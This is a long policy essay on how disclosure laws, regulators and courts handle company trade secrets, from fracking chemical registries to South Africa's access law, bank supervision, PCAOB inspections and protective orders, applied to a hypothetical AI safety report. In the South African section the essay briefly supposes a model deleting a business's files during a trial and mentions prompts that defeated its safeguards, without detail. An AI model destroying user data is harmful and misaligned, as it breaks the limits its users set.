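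EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, suggested that the agency review redactions only when someone requested the document. That would save officials a lot of work, but redactions nobody contested would stand.

When the EPA lets a company keep a chemical's name secret, it publishes a generic name and a unique identifier. The generic name reveals more than a blacked-out name would, and outsiders can use the identifier to connect different filings about the same substance.

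FracFocus is a US registry of the chemicals that companies inject underground to extract oil and gas. Its traditional form listed the ingredients of each commercial product, such as a corrosion inhibitor, under that product's name. FracFocus introduced a second format that lists products and ingredients separately, so that competitors can't easily tell which ingredient belongs to which product. It expected companies to make fewer trade secret claims as a result.

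Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi (2020), in *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18*, compared forms that used separated lists with traditional forms, in a sample of 108,137. Before 2016, when few companies used the separated lists, 56% of those forms withheld at least one ingredient, compared with 91% of traditional forms. FracFocus then made the new format the default. In the third quarter of 2016, 76% of the new forms and 93% of the traditional ones withheld something. By the end of 2018, 88% of the new forms did, compared with 85% of the traditional ones. The companies that adopted the new format early were probably unusually open.

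California was the exception, where companies withheld nothing on any of the 370 forms. The state had started its own reporting system in January 2016, which accepts only separated lists and requires companies to disclose every ingredient to the state, even those they claim as trade secrets. The format alone can't explain the result, because Virginia's forms all used it too, and companies withheld something on 49% of them. A less revealing format seems to work best when companies can't leave anything out.

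How large the problem looks depends on whether studies count forms, ingredients or weight. Trickey and colleagues counted a form with one hidden ingredient the same as a form with dozens. By their count, companies withheld about 18% of individual ingredient entries. An earlier Harvard study of more than 96,000 forms, covered in Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?*, found that the withholding rate rose from 11% in 2011–13 to 16.5% in 2013–15, according to ThinkProgress. That rate must refer to ingredients, since about nine forms in ten hid something. Underhill et al. (2024) measured weight and found that companies withheld the identity of 728 million pounds of chemicals in 2014 and 2.96 billion pounds in 2022. Some of that growth may reflect more drilling or larger wells.

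These fracking figures do not show how many claims were excessive, because FracFocus does not assess whether claims are justified. *Legal Fractures in Chemical* notes that some forms disclosed chemicals that others withheld. This suggests that some claims were excessive, although a company might have a reason to hide that it used a well-known chemical in a particular well. The paper also notes that a property owner could not challenge a claim through the registry.

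### Can rivals combine harmless fragments?

Companies reply that an official who judges one passage at a time can miss what a rival could learn by combining several. An equipment specification, an operating rate and a quantity of raw material may each look harmless but together reveal what a product costs to make. Companies add that nobody can undo a mistaken release.

For GAO's *EPA Could Better Address Concerns About Disseminating Sensitive Business Information* (1999), auditors asked people who research their employers' or clients' competitors for a living about public environmental filings. Some who worked in industry said they had used the filings to estimate rivals' production costs and set their own prices. But outside consultants said the filings were rarely enough without other sources, and that interviews with suppliers, customers and employees were more valuable.

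Companies did not always act as though the danger was serious. New Jersey and Massachusetts required detailed reports on the chemicals entering and leaving each facility. Fewer than 2% of facilities claimed confidentiality, even though the states rarely challenged claims. Industry representatives said that some companies had no proper procedure for identifying sensitive information. If so, few claims can also mean that companies are failing to protect real secrets.

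There is good evidence that disclosure can cause competitive harm. *Learning by Viewing?* (Fetter, Steck and colleagues, 2021) examines shale gas drilling in Pennsylvania. For more than a year, companies had to report the chemicals they used to the state, but competitors had little access to the reports. The researchers obtained these reports, partly through requests under the state's disclosure law, and compared them with reports from the period when anyone could look up a well online.

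Once the chemicals were visible, companies' mixtures became more alike. Wells produced more gas when their mixtures resembled the visible mixtures of the most productive companies. Companies also experimented less with new mixtures, especially the most productive companies, whose experiments were copied most by rivals.

The study also supports the argument about fragments. Pennsylvania companies already had to report how much each well produced, so publishing the chemicals let rivals match mixtures to results. The quality of the well they copied made a difference only when rivals could see that it was in the same region of the state, where the shale was similar.

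The harm came from a rule that required detailed disclosure, not from an official misjudging a claim. Fetter and colleagues did not assess whether the lost experiments outweighed the benefits of spreading better methods. FracFocus's separated lists might not have prevented the copying, because they hide the formula of a supplier's product but still show what went into the well. Publishing only regional totals would hide more, but landowners need to know what a nearby company injected to test their water for it.

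AI developers could make a similar argument about the invented safety report. Its test scores measure the model's performance, much as gas output measures a well's. A passage about training data might reveal little alone but help a rival who can also see the scores and the amount of computing power used. An official should therefore consider what the developer has already published. The developer should identify which records a rival would combine and explain what they would reveal together, because the Ninth Circuit did not accept a loose link to a company's sales as enough in the workforce-report case.

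## Can a disclosure law reach records that never left the company?

Most disclosure laws would not apply to the invented safety report while it stayed inside the AI developer, but an unusual South African law might. The country's constitution gives everyone a right to information that someone else holds, if they need it to exercise or protect any of their rights. The *Promotion of Access to Information Act, 2000* explains how to request it. The Act covers companies, partnerships, sole traders and political parties as well as government. It applies to any record a company possesses or controls, no matter who wrote it or when.

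### From request to court

A requester has to fill in an official form, name the right at stake and explain how the record would help. The Information Regulator (2026), the independent body that enforces the Act, cited court rulings that the record must offer "a substantial advantage or an element of need", though it doesn't have to be indispensable. The company has 30 days to answer and can take up to 30 more if, for example, the request covers a large number of records. If it doesn't answer, the law treats the request as refused.

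A company may withhold its own trade secrets and computer programs. It may also withhold other commercial, financial, scientific or technical information if release would be likely to harm its commercial or financial interests. It may also withhold information if release could reasonably be expected to weaken it in negotiations or against competitors. It must still release whatever it can reasonably separate from the protected parts.

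The rules are stricter for other companies' secrets. The company must refuse to release them, and must also refuse if release would breach a confidentiality agreement. When a request might involve such information, the company itself must notify the affected company within 21 days, whereas in Canada and the United States government agencies do this. The affected company then has 21 days to object, and the company holding the record must decide within 30 days of the notice. If it decides to release the record, it waits another 30 days so that the affected company can complain or go to court.

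This procedure lets a company rule on requests for its own secrets, so the requester needs a way to challenge a refusal. Within 180 days of the refusal, the requester can complain to the Information Regulator, which can read the disputed record in a closed review and try to settle the matter. If that fails, the Regulator can issue a binding enforcement notice. A company head who refuses to comply commits a crime and faces up to three years in prison.

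Either side can then apply to a court within 180 days. The judge can read the record privately, and the company must prove that its refusal was lawful. New procedural rules for these cases take effect on December 11, 2026, according to ENSafrica's *Going To Court Over Access To Information* (2026).

### When safety overrides secrecy

Under section 68(2), a company can't cite its commercial interests to withhold the results of product tests, environmental tests or other investigations if they would reveal a serious risk to public safety or the environment. The risk does not have to be imminent or outweigh the harm to the company. The rule doesn't cover preliminary tests done only to develop a testing method.

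Section 70 goes further, because it applies to any kind of record and overrides confidentiality agreements as well as trade secrets. Canada's override does not cover trade secrets. Section 70 requires the release of a record that would reveal evidence of a substantial breach of the law, or of an imminent and serious risk to public safety or the environment, if the public interest clearly outweighs the harm. A requester can seldom prove what a document reveals without reading it, so the Regulator or a judge probably has to read it for section 70 to work.

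Suppose a South African business learns that the developer's model deleted its files during a trial, and wants the safety report to help it decide whether to sue. The business could cite its right to compensation, and the incident log would clearly help. The developer could withhold the training method as a trade secret, and would have to withhold the supplier's price if the contract was confidential. It could also withhold the prompts that defeated the safeguards, under a separate ground that protects computer systems and public safety. That ground suits the prompts better than Exemption 4 does in the United States.

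The safety rules might not apply to the results of the dangerous-capability tests until after the model's release, when a warning would be less useful. The Act's definition of a public safety risk covers products and services that are "available to the public", and the developer wrote the report before releasing the model.

### The ArcelorMittal case

The leading case on company-held environmental records began on December 15, 2011, when the Vaal Environmental Justice Alliance, a nonprofit, asked the steelmaker ArcelorMittal South Africa for the Environmental Master Plan for its Vanderbijlpark plant and any progress reports. The company's predecessor had developed the plan from specialist studies of groundwater, soil, air and waste. According to the group, the plan set out a 20-year cleanup initially estimated to cost about 1.3 billion rand.

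In February 2012, the Alliance also asked for inspection reports, test results, cleanup plans and official correspondence about a site in Vereeniging where the company had dumped hazardous waste. It tried to get the documents from regulators too, but failed.

ArcelorMittal's lawyers first asked how the Alliance had learned of the plan's "alleged existence", although the company's annual reports mentioned it. In April 2012, the company refused both requests, saying the Alliance had not identified a right it was entitled to protect. In court, the company accused the Alliance of a "fishing expedition" and of acting as a parallel regulator. It also argued that the plan was outdated and scientifically flawed, partly because the consultants had judged pollution against the strictest standards available.

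The High Court ordered ArcelorMittal to hand over all the records, and five appeal judges unanimously upheld the order on November 26, 2014. In *Company Secretary of Arcelormittal South Africa v Vaal Environmental Justice Alliance*, Judge Navsa (2014) held that the group could rely on the environmental laws named in its request, which give effect to the constitutional right to a healthy environment. He accepted that the group was entitled to monitor a major polluter. He reasoned that the old measurements were useful as a baseline for later ones, and that if the consultants had drawn the wrong conclusions, the company could say so.

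ArcelorMittal had until December 17, 2014 to comply, according to Lawyers for Human Rights' *Victory for Vaal communities* (2014). That was three years and two days after the first request.

Navsa wrote that there was "no room for secrecy" in such circumstances, but the case has little bearing on trade secrets because the Act's commercial exemptions were not in dispute. The judges decided who may ask for a company's environmental records, but they did not rule on what the company may redact.

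### Proving commercial harm

The Information Regulator considered commercial harm in May 2026, in a case against the mining company Sibanye-Stillwater. In August 2023, a university law clinic had asked for five years of the company's reports to the government on its commitments to workers and local communities. Sibanye replied that readers would misinterpret one year's spending, since the company had five years to meet its commitments. It feared damage to its reputation, share price and negotiations with suppliers.

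The Information Regulator called this "mere speculation" and ordered Sibanye to release the reports. It also found it strange that Sibanye thought itself unable to respond if someone presented them unfairly. *Landmark Ruling For Private Bodies Under PAIA*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, objects that demanding factual evidence sets the bar too high because the Act's test is only whether harm is "likely" or "could reasonably be expected", though a prediction of harm can need evidence too.

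### Requests to technology companies

Social media companies have avoided the question of commercial harm by denying that the Act applies to them. Before South Africa's 2024 election, the Campaign for Free Expression, an advocacy group, asked Meta what threats to the election it had identified and how it was dealing with misinformation. Techpoint Africa reports that Meta refused two weeks later, saying it was a Delaware corporation with no legal presence in South Africa. Google, X and TikTok also refused. According to Daily Maverick (2024), none of them supplied the documents, although Google offered some information informally.

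The Regulator's chairperson, Pansy Tlakula, rejected Meta's argument after a preliminary investigation (Press Council, 2024, *Investigation launched into Meta’s attempt to avoid South African law*). In September 2024, she widened the investigation to Google and X (Ndlovu, 2024, *Information Regulator expands its South African election probe to include Google*). More than a year later, Google and Meta were still refusing, and the Regulator had sought a legal opinion on its powers over companies registered abroad (Mawson, 2025, *SA’s information watchdog takes on ‘Big Tech’*).

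Nobody appears to have tested the Act on an AI developer's safety records. A developer based in California could make the same argument as Meta. Even if it lost, the main threat it faced would be the prosecution of an executive who might never visit South Africa. A request to a local company that uses the model would avoid this problem, but that company would have only the documents the developer had given it, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement.

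### Contractors and private bodies with public functions

The Act has two other routes to records in private hands. If a government body hires a contractor, the records the contractor holds in that role count as the government body's own, and a requester can ask for them without naming a right. The same rule applies between companies, so an outside auditor's working papers could count as the records of the AI developer that hired it, though a requester would need to name a right to ask for them.

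A private body can also count as a public one for some of its work. In January 2026, the Regulator treated the Johannesburg Stock Exchange as a public body because the disputed records came from its work monitoring the market. Inhlanhla Ventures, a company that suspected manipulation in trades that had hurt it in May 2020, wanted to know who was behind them. Because the exchange was treated as a public body, the company's reasons for asking were irrelevant, according to Daily Maverick's *JSE gets a whipping at the Information Regulator*. The Regulator set aside the exchange's refusal and told it to notify everyone involved in the trades so that they could object.

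Other countries rely mainly on such links to government. Australia's Freedom of Information Act 1982 requires agencies to ensure that certain contracts let them obtain documents from companies that provide services to the public on their behalf. Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers information that a contractor holds on behalf of a public authority, and ministers can extend it to private bodies with public functions. India's Right to Information Act 2005 reaches further, because it covers information about a private body that a public authority can obtain under another law. US law, as *Forsham* showed, does not cover records merely because an agency could obtain them.

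A contract clause would probably do little for AI safety. If a developer sells a chatbot to a tax office, the clause might cover records of how the chatbot performed there, but not the tests the developer ran on the underlying model before any sale. India's approach would cover those tests if a regulator had the power to demand them, though exemptions would still apply.

### Burdens, competitors and the need to name a right

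The main objection to South Africa's approach is that it burdens businesses that have nothing to do with government. Companies must publish a manual describing the records they hold, unless the justice minister exempts them. Mondaq's *PAIA Annual Report Deadline* (2026) says companies must also report each year on the requests they receive, although the section it cites says only that they "may" do so. The Act lets companies charge for long searches, which reduces their costs. Navsa also endorsed an earlier warning against forcing companies to open their books over minor errors.

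Competitors are less of a threat under the Act than under most disclosure laws, because a requester must name a right and a wish to catch up with a rival does not qualify. Businesses can still use the Act when they have a claim of their own. *Information Regulator Shares Outcomes of Complaints Investigated and Assessments Conducted* (Tlakula, 2024) describes an order that a music licensing body give royalty records to a trading company. The record label Gallo later supplied them. The Act's section on access to company records does not forbid requesters from sharing what they obtain, so a developer could not rely on a customer who obtained its safety report to keep it from rivals.

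The need to name a right also blocks people with good reasons to request records. Adams & Adams' *Lessons From Court* (2026) describes a recent High Court case in which a former employee failed to get his personnel file because he had not identified an enforceable right and had used an outdated form. Advocacy groups have done better, since the ArcelorMittal judges let one rely on environmental laws that protect everyone. A group worried about AI has no equally obvious laws to cite, so it might have to connect a general danger, such as AI helping with cyberattacks, to a particular right of particular people.

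### What the compliance data show

The available figures mostly measure paperwork. Based on counts in *The regulator is watching* (2026), by the law firm Werksmans, 417 of 853 public bodies (49%) filed their annual reports on requests between April 1 and August 18, 2026. That was up from 278 (33%) in 2023/24. Werksmans says private bodies did even worse that year.

The results of other checks on companies looked better. In 2024, Tlakula announced that all 27 listed companies her office had assessed were "generally compliant". But these assessments cover policies and procedures, so a company can pass and still refuse every request for records. Acts Online's *Information Regulator Reports on PAIA Compliance and Enforcement* (2025) reports that the Regulator later assessed 80 organizations, including social media companies, and found that many had not made their manuals publicly accessible.

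The most useful figure would be how often companies grant requests for records, but the Act requires the Regulator to publish the number of requests granted and refused only for each public body, not for private ones. The few known successes against companies may therefore be exceptions.

Enforcement is slow. The law clinic waited two years and eight months for the order against Sibanye. A government employee who complained in August 2023 about a withheld legal opinion waited until November 2026, as ITWeb's *InfoReg calls out DPSA in cellphone allowance dispute* reports.

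An order does not guarantee release either. The Regulator can't fine an organization for ignoring one; it has to file a criminal complaint. By November 2025, it had referred three cases to the police, according to Moonstone's *Information Regulator turns to SAPS over PAIA non-compliance*. Werksmans reports that the Regulator now wants Parliament to let it issue fines, and to let it release a record itself if the holder has not obeyed an order within 180 days. The Regulator would need its own copy of the record to release it, so protecting a company's secret would also depend on the Regulator's security.

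## How do regulators examine company secrets without releasing them?

Regulators routinely read confidential company records. For example, bank examiners review loan files, and competition officials read internal price lists. The laws that allow this treat reading a record and publishing it as separate powers.

Most of these laws do five things. They let the regulator compel the company to hand over records, require officials to keep what they read confidential, and set penalties, including prosecution, for officials who leak it. They also limit what else the regulator may do with the information and govern what it may publish. Under such a law, a regulator could demand the whole of the invented AI safety report, including the training method, but could not use the method for unrelated purposes. An inspector who sold the method to a rival would risk prison. The public might get only a statement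 on whether the safeguards were adequate.

Under such a law, a company usually can't withhold a record on the grounds that it is secret. In one case, an EU court ruled that companies have no right to cite business secrecy when the European Commission orders them to produce a document, according to a summary in the legal database Lexploria. The Commission considers secrecy later, when it decides who else may see the document.

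### Bank examinations

US bank supervision is among the most secretive of these systems. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises many of the country's banks. Federal regulations define its "confidential supervisory information" as nonpublic information that it creates or obtains while supervising or investigating a bank, and anything derived from that information. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) has a separate exemption for bank examination records, so officials don't have to work out whether each passage is commercially sensitive.

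The bank must also keep this information confidential. It "remains the property of the Board", according to the Federal Reserve's rule, reprinted by CustomsMobile, a website that carries federal regulations. With some exceptions, nobody who holds the information may disclose it without written permission from the Federal Reserve's General Counsel. Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules* explains that a bank may not show its examination findings to a potential buyer, the company insuring its directors or someone suing it.

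The Federal Reserve considers that leaking confidential supervisory information (CSI) can be a crime under a statute on misappropriating government property. NYU's *10 Key Takeaways from the Federal Reserve’s Final Rule on CSI* reports that the threat of prosecution discouraged banks from sharing findings internally and with outside advisers. When the agency revised its rules in 2020, it said that accidental leaks would not lead to prosecution. The statute may also cover less than the agency's view implies. In 2022, the federal appeals court in New York ruled in *United States v. Blaszczak* that a health agency's confidential plans for payment rates were not a "thing of value" under the statute. A company's trade secret is more likely to count as property, and the Trade Secrets Act separately punishes federal employees who leak one.

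Banks have a special reason to want this much secrecy. If examiners publicly criticize a bank's finances, its customers might withdraw their money within days, which could ruin a bank that would otherwise fix the problem. An AI developer has no depositors, so it can't use this argument to keep every official finding about it secret.

### Audit inspections and the 12-month rule

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, and its inspectors read working papers that contain those companies' financial secrets. Unlike any other US regulator with inspection powers, it must by law publish a report on every inspection of these auditors, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

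Part I of each PCAOB inspection report describes, among other things, audits in which the firm had too little evidence to support its opinion. The law lets the Board decide most of the reports' form and content. PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass* recounts that the Board decided early on not to name the company whose audit was deficient. Readers can therefore see that an audit firm did poor work, but not whose accounts were affected.

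Part II covers weaknesses in the firm's system of quality control, such as poor supervision of its audits. PCAOB's *Remediation* explains that the Board initially withholds this part from the public and publishes the criticisms only if the firm fails to address them to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months.

The Board has carried out this threat. In 2011, it published criticisms of Deloitte, one of the four largest firms. PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* warned that the Board would publish such criticisms whenever a firm had not taken "sufficiently meaningful steps" in time. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues* describes a later batch covering Deloitte, Grant Thornton and nine other firms.

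The 12-month rule gives a firm a strong reason to fix its problems and makes it less risky to admit them to an inspector. But clients never learn about a weakness that the firm corrected in time, even if it affected their own audits, and the public has to trust the Board's judgment that the firm corrected it.

An AI regulator could adapt the rule. Suppose the developer's incident log showed that it had no reliable way of checking whether its fixes worked. The regulator could raise this privately and publish the criticism if the developer had not dealt with it by a deadline. The deadline would have to be much shorter than twelve months, because the model might no longer be in use by then. The rule would also be unsuitable for a hazard that users need to know about immediately.

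### Secrets in EU competition cases

The European Commission investigates cartels and reviews mergers, and its files contain secrets from many companies in the same industry. It can't withhold the whole file, because a company it accuses has a right to see the evidence. That company is often a competitor of the companies that supplied the evidence.

The Commission usually asks for two versions of each document. Its officials read the confidential version, and the other parties get one with the secrets removed or replaced with less precise information. For example, a market share of 23.4% might become "20–30%".

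The Commission and the company sometimes disagree about what is secret. In the 1980s, the Commission investigated Akzo, a chemical company, after a complaint from a smaller rival, ECS. Akzo marked certain documents as confidential. The Commission gave some of them to ECS anyway and told Akzo four days later, according to Quimbee's *Akzo Chemie BV and Akzo Chemie UK Ltd. v. Commission*. In 1986, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should have heard Akzo's objections, given it a reasoned decision and allowed it time to go to court before releasing anything.

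Rules issued by the European Commission (2011) set out a procedure for applying the ruling. The competition department tells the company in writing what it plans to disclose and why, and sets a deadline for comments. A company that still objects can go to the hearing officer, a Commission official who is separate from the investigating team. The hearing officer may find that the information is not confidential, or that an overriding interest justifies disclosing it. In either case, the company gets a reasoned decision with a release date at least one week away. The company can go to court before that date, but suing does not automatically stop the release, so it must also ask the judge to suspend it.

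The same procedure applies when the Commission wants to publish information. In one case, the Commission fined companies for running a cartel in hydrogen peroxide, a bleaching chemical, and later proposed to publish a fuller version of its decision. Some of the details came from companies that had confessed in return for lower fines or none. The hearing officer rejected their requests for confidentiality in May 2012, and the EU's General Court upheld those decisions in 2015. The lawyers Machado Borges and Cortes Martins note that the Commission had never specifically promised not to publish more, so the companies could not claim that it had broken a promise.

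In *Evonik Degussa v Commission* (2017), the EU Court of Justice ruled partly for Evonik on appeal. It held that the hearing officer should have considered whether the company had a legitimate expectation of secrecy. The court also presumed that business information more than five years old is no longer secret, which spares officials from arguing about every old document. A company can rebut this presumption by showing that the information is still essential to its commercial position.

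Redaction doesn't work if the accused company needs the secret information for its defense. For example, the Commission might object to a merger because of a statistical model built on rivals' prices, and nobody can check the model from price ranges. The hearing officer can then allow restricted access to evidence that is indispensable to the defense, such as through a data room, where the merging companies' outside lawyers and economists study the figures on computers that the Commission provides. They may not copy the data or tell their clients what it contains, and officials check their written report for secrets before it leaves the room. US courts use protective orders for a similar purpose.

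Data rooms protect large datasets better than they protect ideas. An economist who inspects 50,000 prices will not remember them, but an engineer could easily remember the main idea behind a training method. An AI regulator could therefore use a data room more safely for test logs than for a three-page explanation of how the developer made its model cheaper to train.

### Vetted researchers and online platforms

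The EU's Digital Services Act opens internal company data to academics, whereas in the cases above only officials or advisers to a party read the secrets. Article 40 requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give "vetted researchers" data for studying systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections.

Researchers apply to a national regulator. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, and disclose who is funding the work. They must also show that they can keep the data secure and that they need the particular data they request. Their research must study risks in the EU, and they must commit to publishing the results free of charge. The independence requirement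 should exclude most competitors, which ordinary disclosure laws cannot do.

The regulator in the country where the platform is based decides whether to approve the application, even if the researcher applies through another country's regulator. For most large platforms, that country is Ireland. If its regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets the terms of access.

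The platform can ask for changes on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, "in particular trade secrets" (the Act, as reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). It must also suggest another way of providing access. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) adds that commercial considerations are a reason to change how the researcher gets access, not to refuse it automatically. For instance, the researcher may be required to work in a secure environment that logs what each person does.

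| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Regulator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for changes to the request | Platform | 15 days |
| Rule on the changes | Regulator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Choose a mediator and start | Both | 20 working days |
| Mediate | Both | Up to 40 working days |

If every step took its full time, the process would last nearly eight months. The regulator does not have to take part in mediation, and if mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands. The platform can also go to court at any stage. Under Irish law, once the regulator has issued a request, the platform must provide the data unless it successfully challenges the request (Law Reform Commission, *Broadcasting Act 2009*, 2009).

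The detailed rules on researchers' access to platform data took effect in late October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller. Platforms therefore had no approved requests to object to, so nobody yet knows how regulators will treat trade-secret claims.

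The first obstacle has been the application. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a request for TikTok data, submitted the day the application portal opened, to study paid political content during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The request included TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. The team applied through the Dutch regulator, whose assessment turned out to be non-binding. The Irish regulator rejected the request on February 19, 2026, because the team had failed five of the seven criteria. They had failed to prove that they worked for universities because their documents were in the wrong language.

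The two researchers concluded that applying is a legal procedure that requires help from a university's lawyers and security staff. They did not object to strict safeguards for sensitive data. But a system that only well-staffed universities can use will produce few independent checks, even if it protects secrets well.

Platforms decide on requests for data that is already public, and their approval rates differ widely. Snurblog reports that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters. That variation is a good reason to let a regulator decide on requests for internal data, even if the regulator is slow.

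Researchers who gain access may still receive inaccurate data, because platforms supply it themselves. Victor Alamercery, a Commission representative, said in November that researchers would have to cross-check it against other sources, such as court documents and advertising registers (Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*).

Article 40 will soon apply to an AI developer. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and the company has until January 2027 to comply, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the obligations apply to ChatGPT's search function. A researcher could probably ask for internal tests of how that function answers questions about an election. Tests of whether the underlying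 model could help someone make a pathogen are a harder case and fit better under the EU AI Act.

### When the government must pay

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that whether the government owes a company compensation for using or disclosing its secrets depends largely on the law in force when the company submitted them. The Court reasoned that Monsanto had accepted the law's later, less protective terms in return for permission to sell its pesticides, and that those terms only had to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

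The Court also held that Monsanto could not use its property claim to block the disclosures in advance and had to seek compensation afterwards. Compensation is a poor substitute for secrecy because a trade secret is hard to price.

A later case makes it less certain that this reasoning would apply to AI. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that raisin growers had accepted the loss of part of their crop by choosing to sell raisins. The Supreme Court disagreed because selling raisins is not a special government benefit. It said *Monsanto* was different because that case involved dangerous chemicals. AI developers generally need no US license to release a model, so they could compare themselves to the raisin growers. A regulator would reply that its rules, like the pesticide law, require information about a product's hazards.

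A legislature can reduce this risk by stating the terms before companies submit anything. It could say that the regulator will publish test scores, will never publish training methods, and will not use one developer's results to approve another's model. *Monsanto* suggests that if the legislature later wants the regulator to publish more, it should apply the change only to reports that developers submit after the change takes effect.

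### Who checks the regulator?

Confidential supervision can hide a regulator's own failures, as it did with Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review, published the following month, reported that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. It also concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. Depositors and investors could not see any of this while the bank was open.

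A regulator may also become too friendly with the companies it oversees, which scholars call capture. Secrecy makes capture hard to prove or rule out, as the PCAOB's latest reports on the four largest audit firms show. The share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies was 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, it fell from 37% to 5% in two years. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, the odds that chance explains the overall drop from 2024 to 2025 are 1 in 14,000.

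The firms may have improved, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had also recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. A firm can privately ask the Board to change a draft finding, and can then ask the SEC to review the final report. The article suggests that such challenges succeeded, but presents this as speculation because the law keeps the process secret. Audit firms may tell their clients what changed, and Congress could probably find out too.

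Defenders of confidentiality reply that inspectors depend on people speaking openly, an argument also made in the nuclear operators' case. An employee who trusts an examiner may mention a problem that nobody has written down yet. The argument is plausible, but the judges in the nuclear case struggled to find evidence for it.

The argument justifies protecting what a company tells a regulator, but it gives much less reason to hide what the regulator did with the information. A regulator could publish the number of problems it found, how many stayed unresolved past their deadlines, and how many findings it dropped or softened after the company objected. None of those figures would help a competitor. The PCAOB's published deficiency rates let outsiders notice the sudden improvement, and a count of dropped findings would have explained much of it.

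## How do courts let outside experts inspect a company's secrets?

US courts often let a company's opponents in a lawsuit read its secrets, on condition that they keep them confidential and use them only in that case. Each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery, and a company usually can't refuse just because a document contains a trade secret. But it can ask the judge for a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. The data rooms in EU competition cases work in a similar way. In a US product-safety lawsuit, though, the experts work for people who say the company harmed them, which gives the experts a strong reason to keep looking for faults.

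### How a protective order works

A good example is the US District Court, Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*, a model that parties can adapt to their case. The company labels each sensitive document or passage before handing it over:

| Label | What it covers | Who on the other side may read it |
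|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Information that qualifies for protection under federal court rules | Outside lawyers, experts, and employees who need it for the case |
| Highly confidential – attorneys' eyes only | Extremely sensitive information whose disclosure would risk serious harm that milder limits could not prevent | Outside lawyers and approved experts, and sometimes in-house lawyers with no role in competitive decisions |
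| Highly confidential – source code | Code, formulas and detailed engineering designs of the same sensitivity | Outside lawyers and approved experts |

An "attorneys' eyes only" order lets experts, as well as attorneys, read the material. WIPO explains in a guide for judges that these orders must keep the most sensitive information from the people who make the other side's competitive decisions, as well as from the public.

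If someone sued over the invented AI safety report, the developer might label the incident log "confidential," the test scores "attorneys' eyes only," and the training method "source code." If the supplier's contract had a confidentiality clause, the developer would have to warn the supplier. The supplier would then have 14 days to object or seek its own protective order.

Experts must agree in writing to obey the court's order and accept that a judge could punish violations as contempt of court. They can't be past or current employees of either side or of a competitor, and at the time they are hired as experts, they can't expect to become one. Before an expert sees information in the two most sensitive categories, the company gets the expert's résumé and a list of everyone who has paid the expert for work in their field in the past five years. The company then has 14 days to object. If the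 dispute reaches a judge, the company must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need for that expert.

An optional clause in the model order bars anyone who has read the most sensitive material from helping to write patents in the same field until two years after the case ends. The order does not stop an expert from taking a job with a rival after the case, but the expert must still keep the material secret.

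The other side can challenge a confidentiality label at any time. The two sides must first discuss the challenge by voice rather than email. If they can't agree, the company has at most 21 days from the challenge to ask the judge to keep the label, and it loses the label if it misses the deadline. The company also has the burden of proof. A challenger has a big advantage over someone requesting records under a disclosure law, because the challenger's lawyers have already read the document.

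Anyone who files a document labeled confidential in court must ask the judge to seal the specific material and show that the law protects it, because the label alone does not keep it secret. Within 60 days after the case and any appeals end, the side that received the company's documents must return or destroy its copies and certify in writing that it has done so. Its lawyers may still keep an archive of court papers, expert reports and their own notes, even if these contain secrets.

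### Inside a source-code room

Source code needs extra protection because anyone with a digital copy could send it to a rival in seconds. Under the model order, the company puts the code on a computer with no internet or network connection, in a secured room, often at its own lawyers' office. Visitors can search the code but can't copy it to any device. The company may watch them, but only to make sure they don't copy or record anything.

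Visitors can ask for printouts of limited portions of the code that they need for court papers, expert reports or questioning witnesses, but not just to read it on paper. They must lock up the printouts, may not scan them, and must keep a record of everyone who has inspected the code.

The parties often argue about the details of an inspection. K&L Gates' *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc* (2013) summarizes a patent case in which EPL and Apple disagreed about recording devices in the inspection room, and Apple promised to provide a landline. The judge refused to let EPL make electronic copies of Apple's code. If Apple objected to a request for printouts, EPL had to show why it needed them.

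The US District Court, Central District of California's *Case Protective Order* (2011) set much stricter terms for federal lawsuits alleging unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. The plaintiffs had to name each new visitor at least ten days in advance. If Toyota objected, that person had to stay out until the dispute was resolved.

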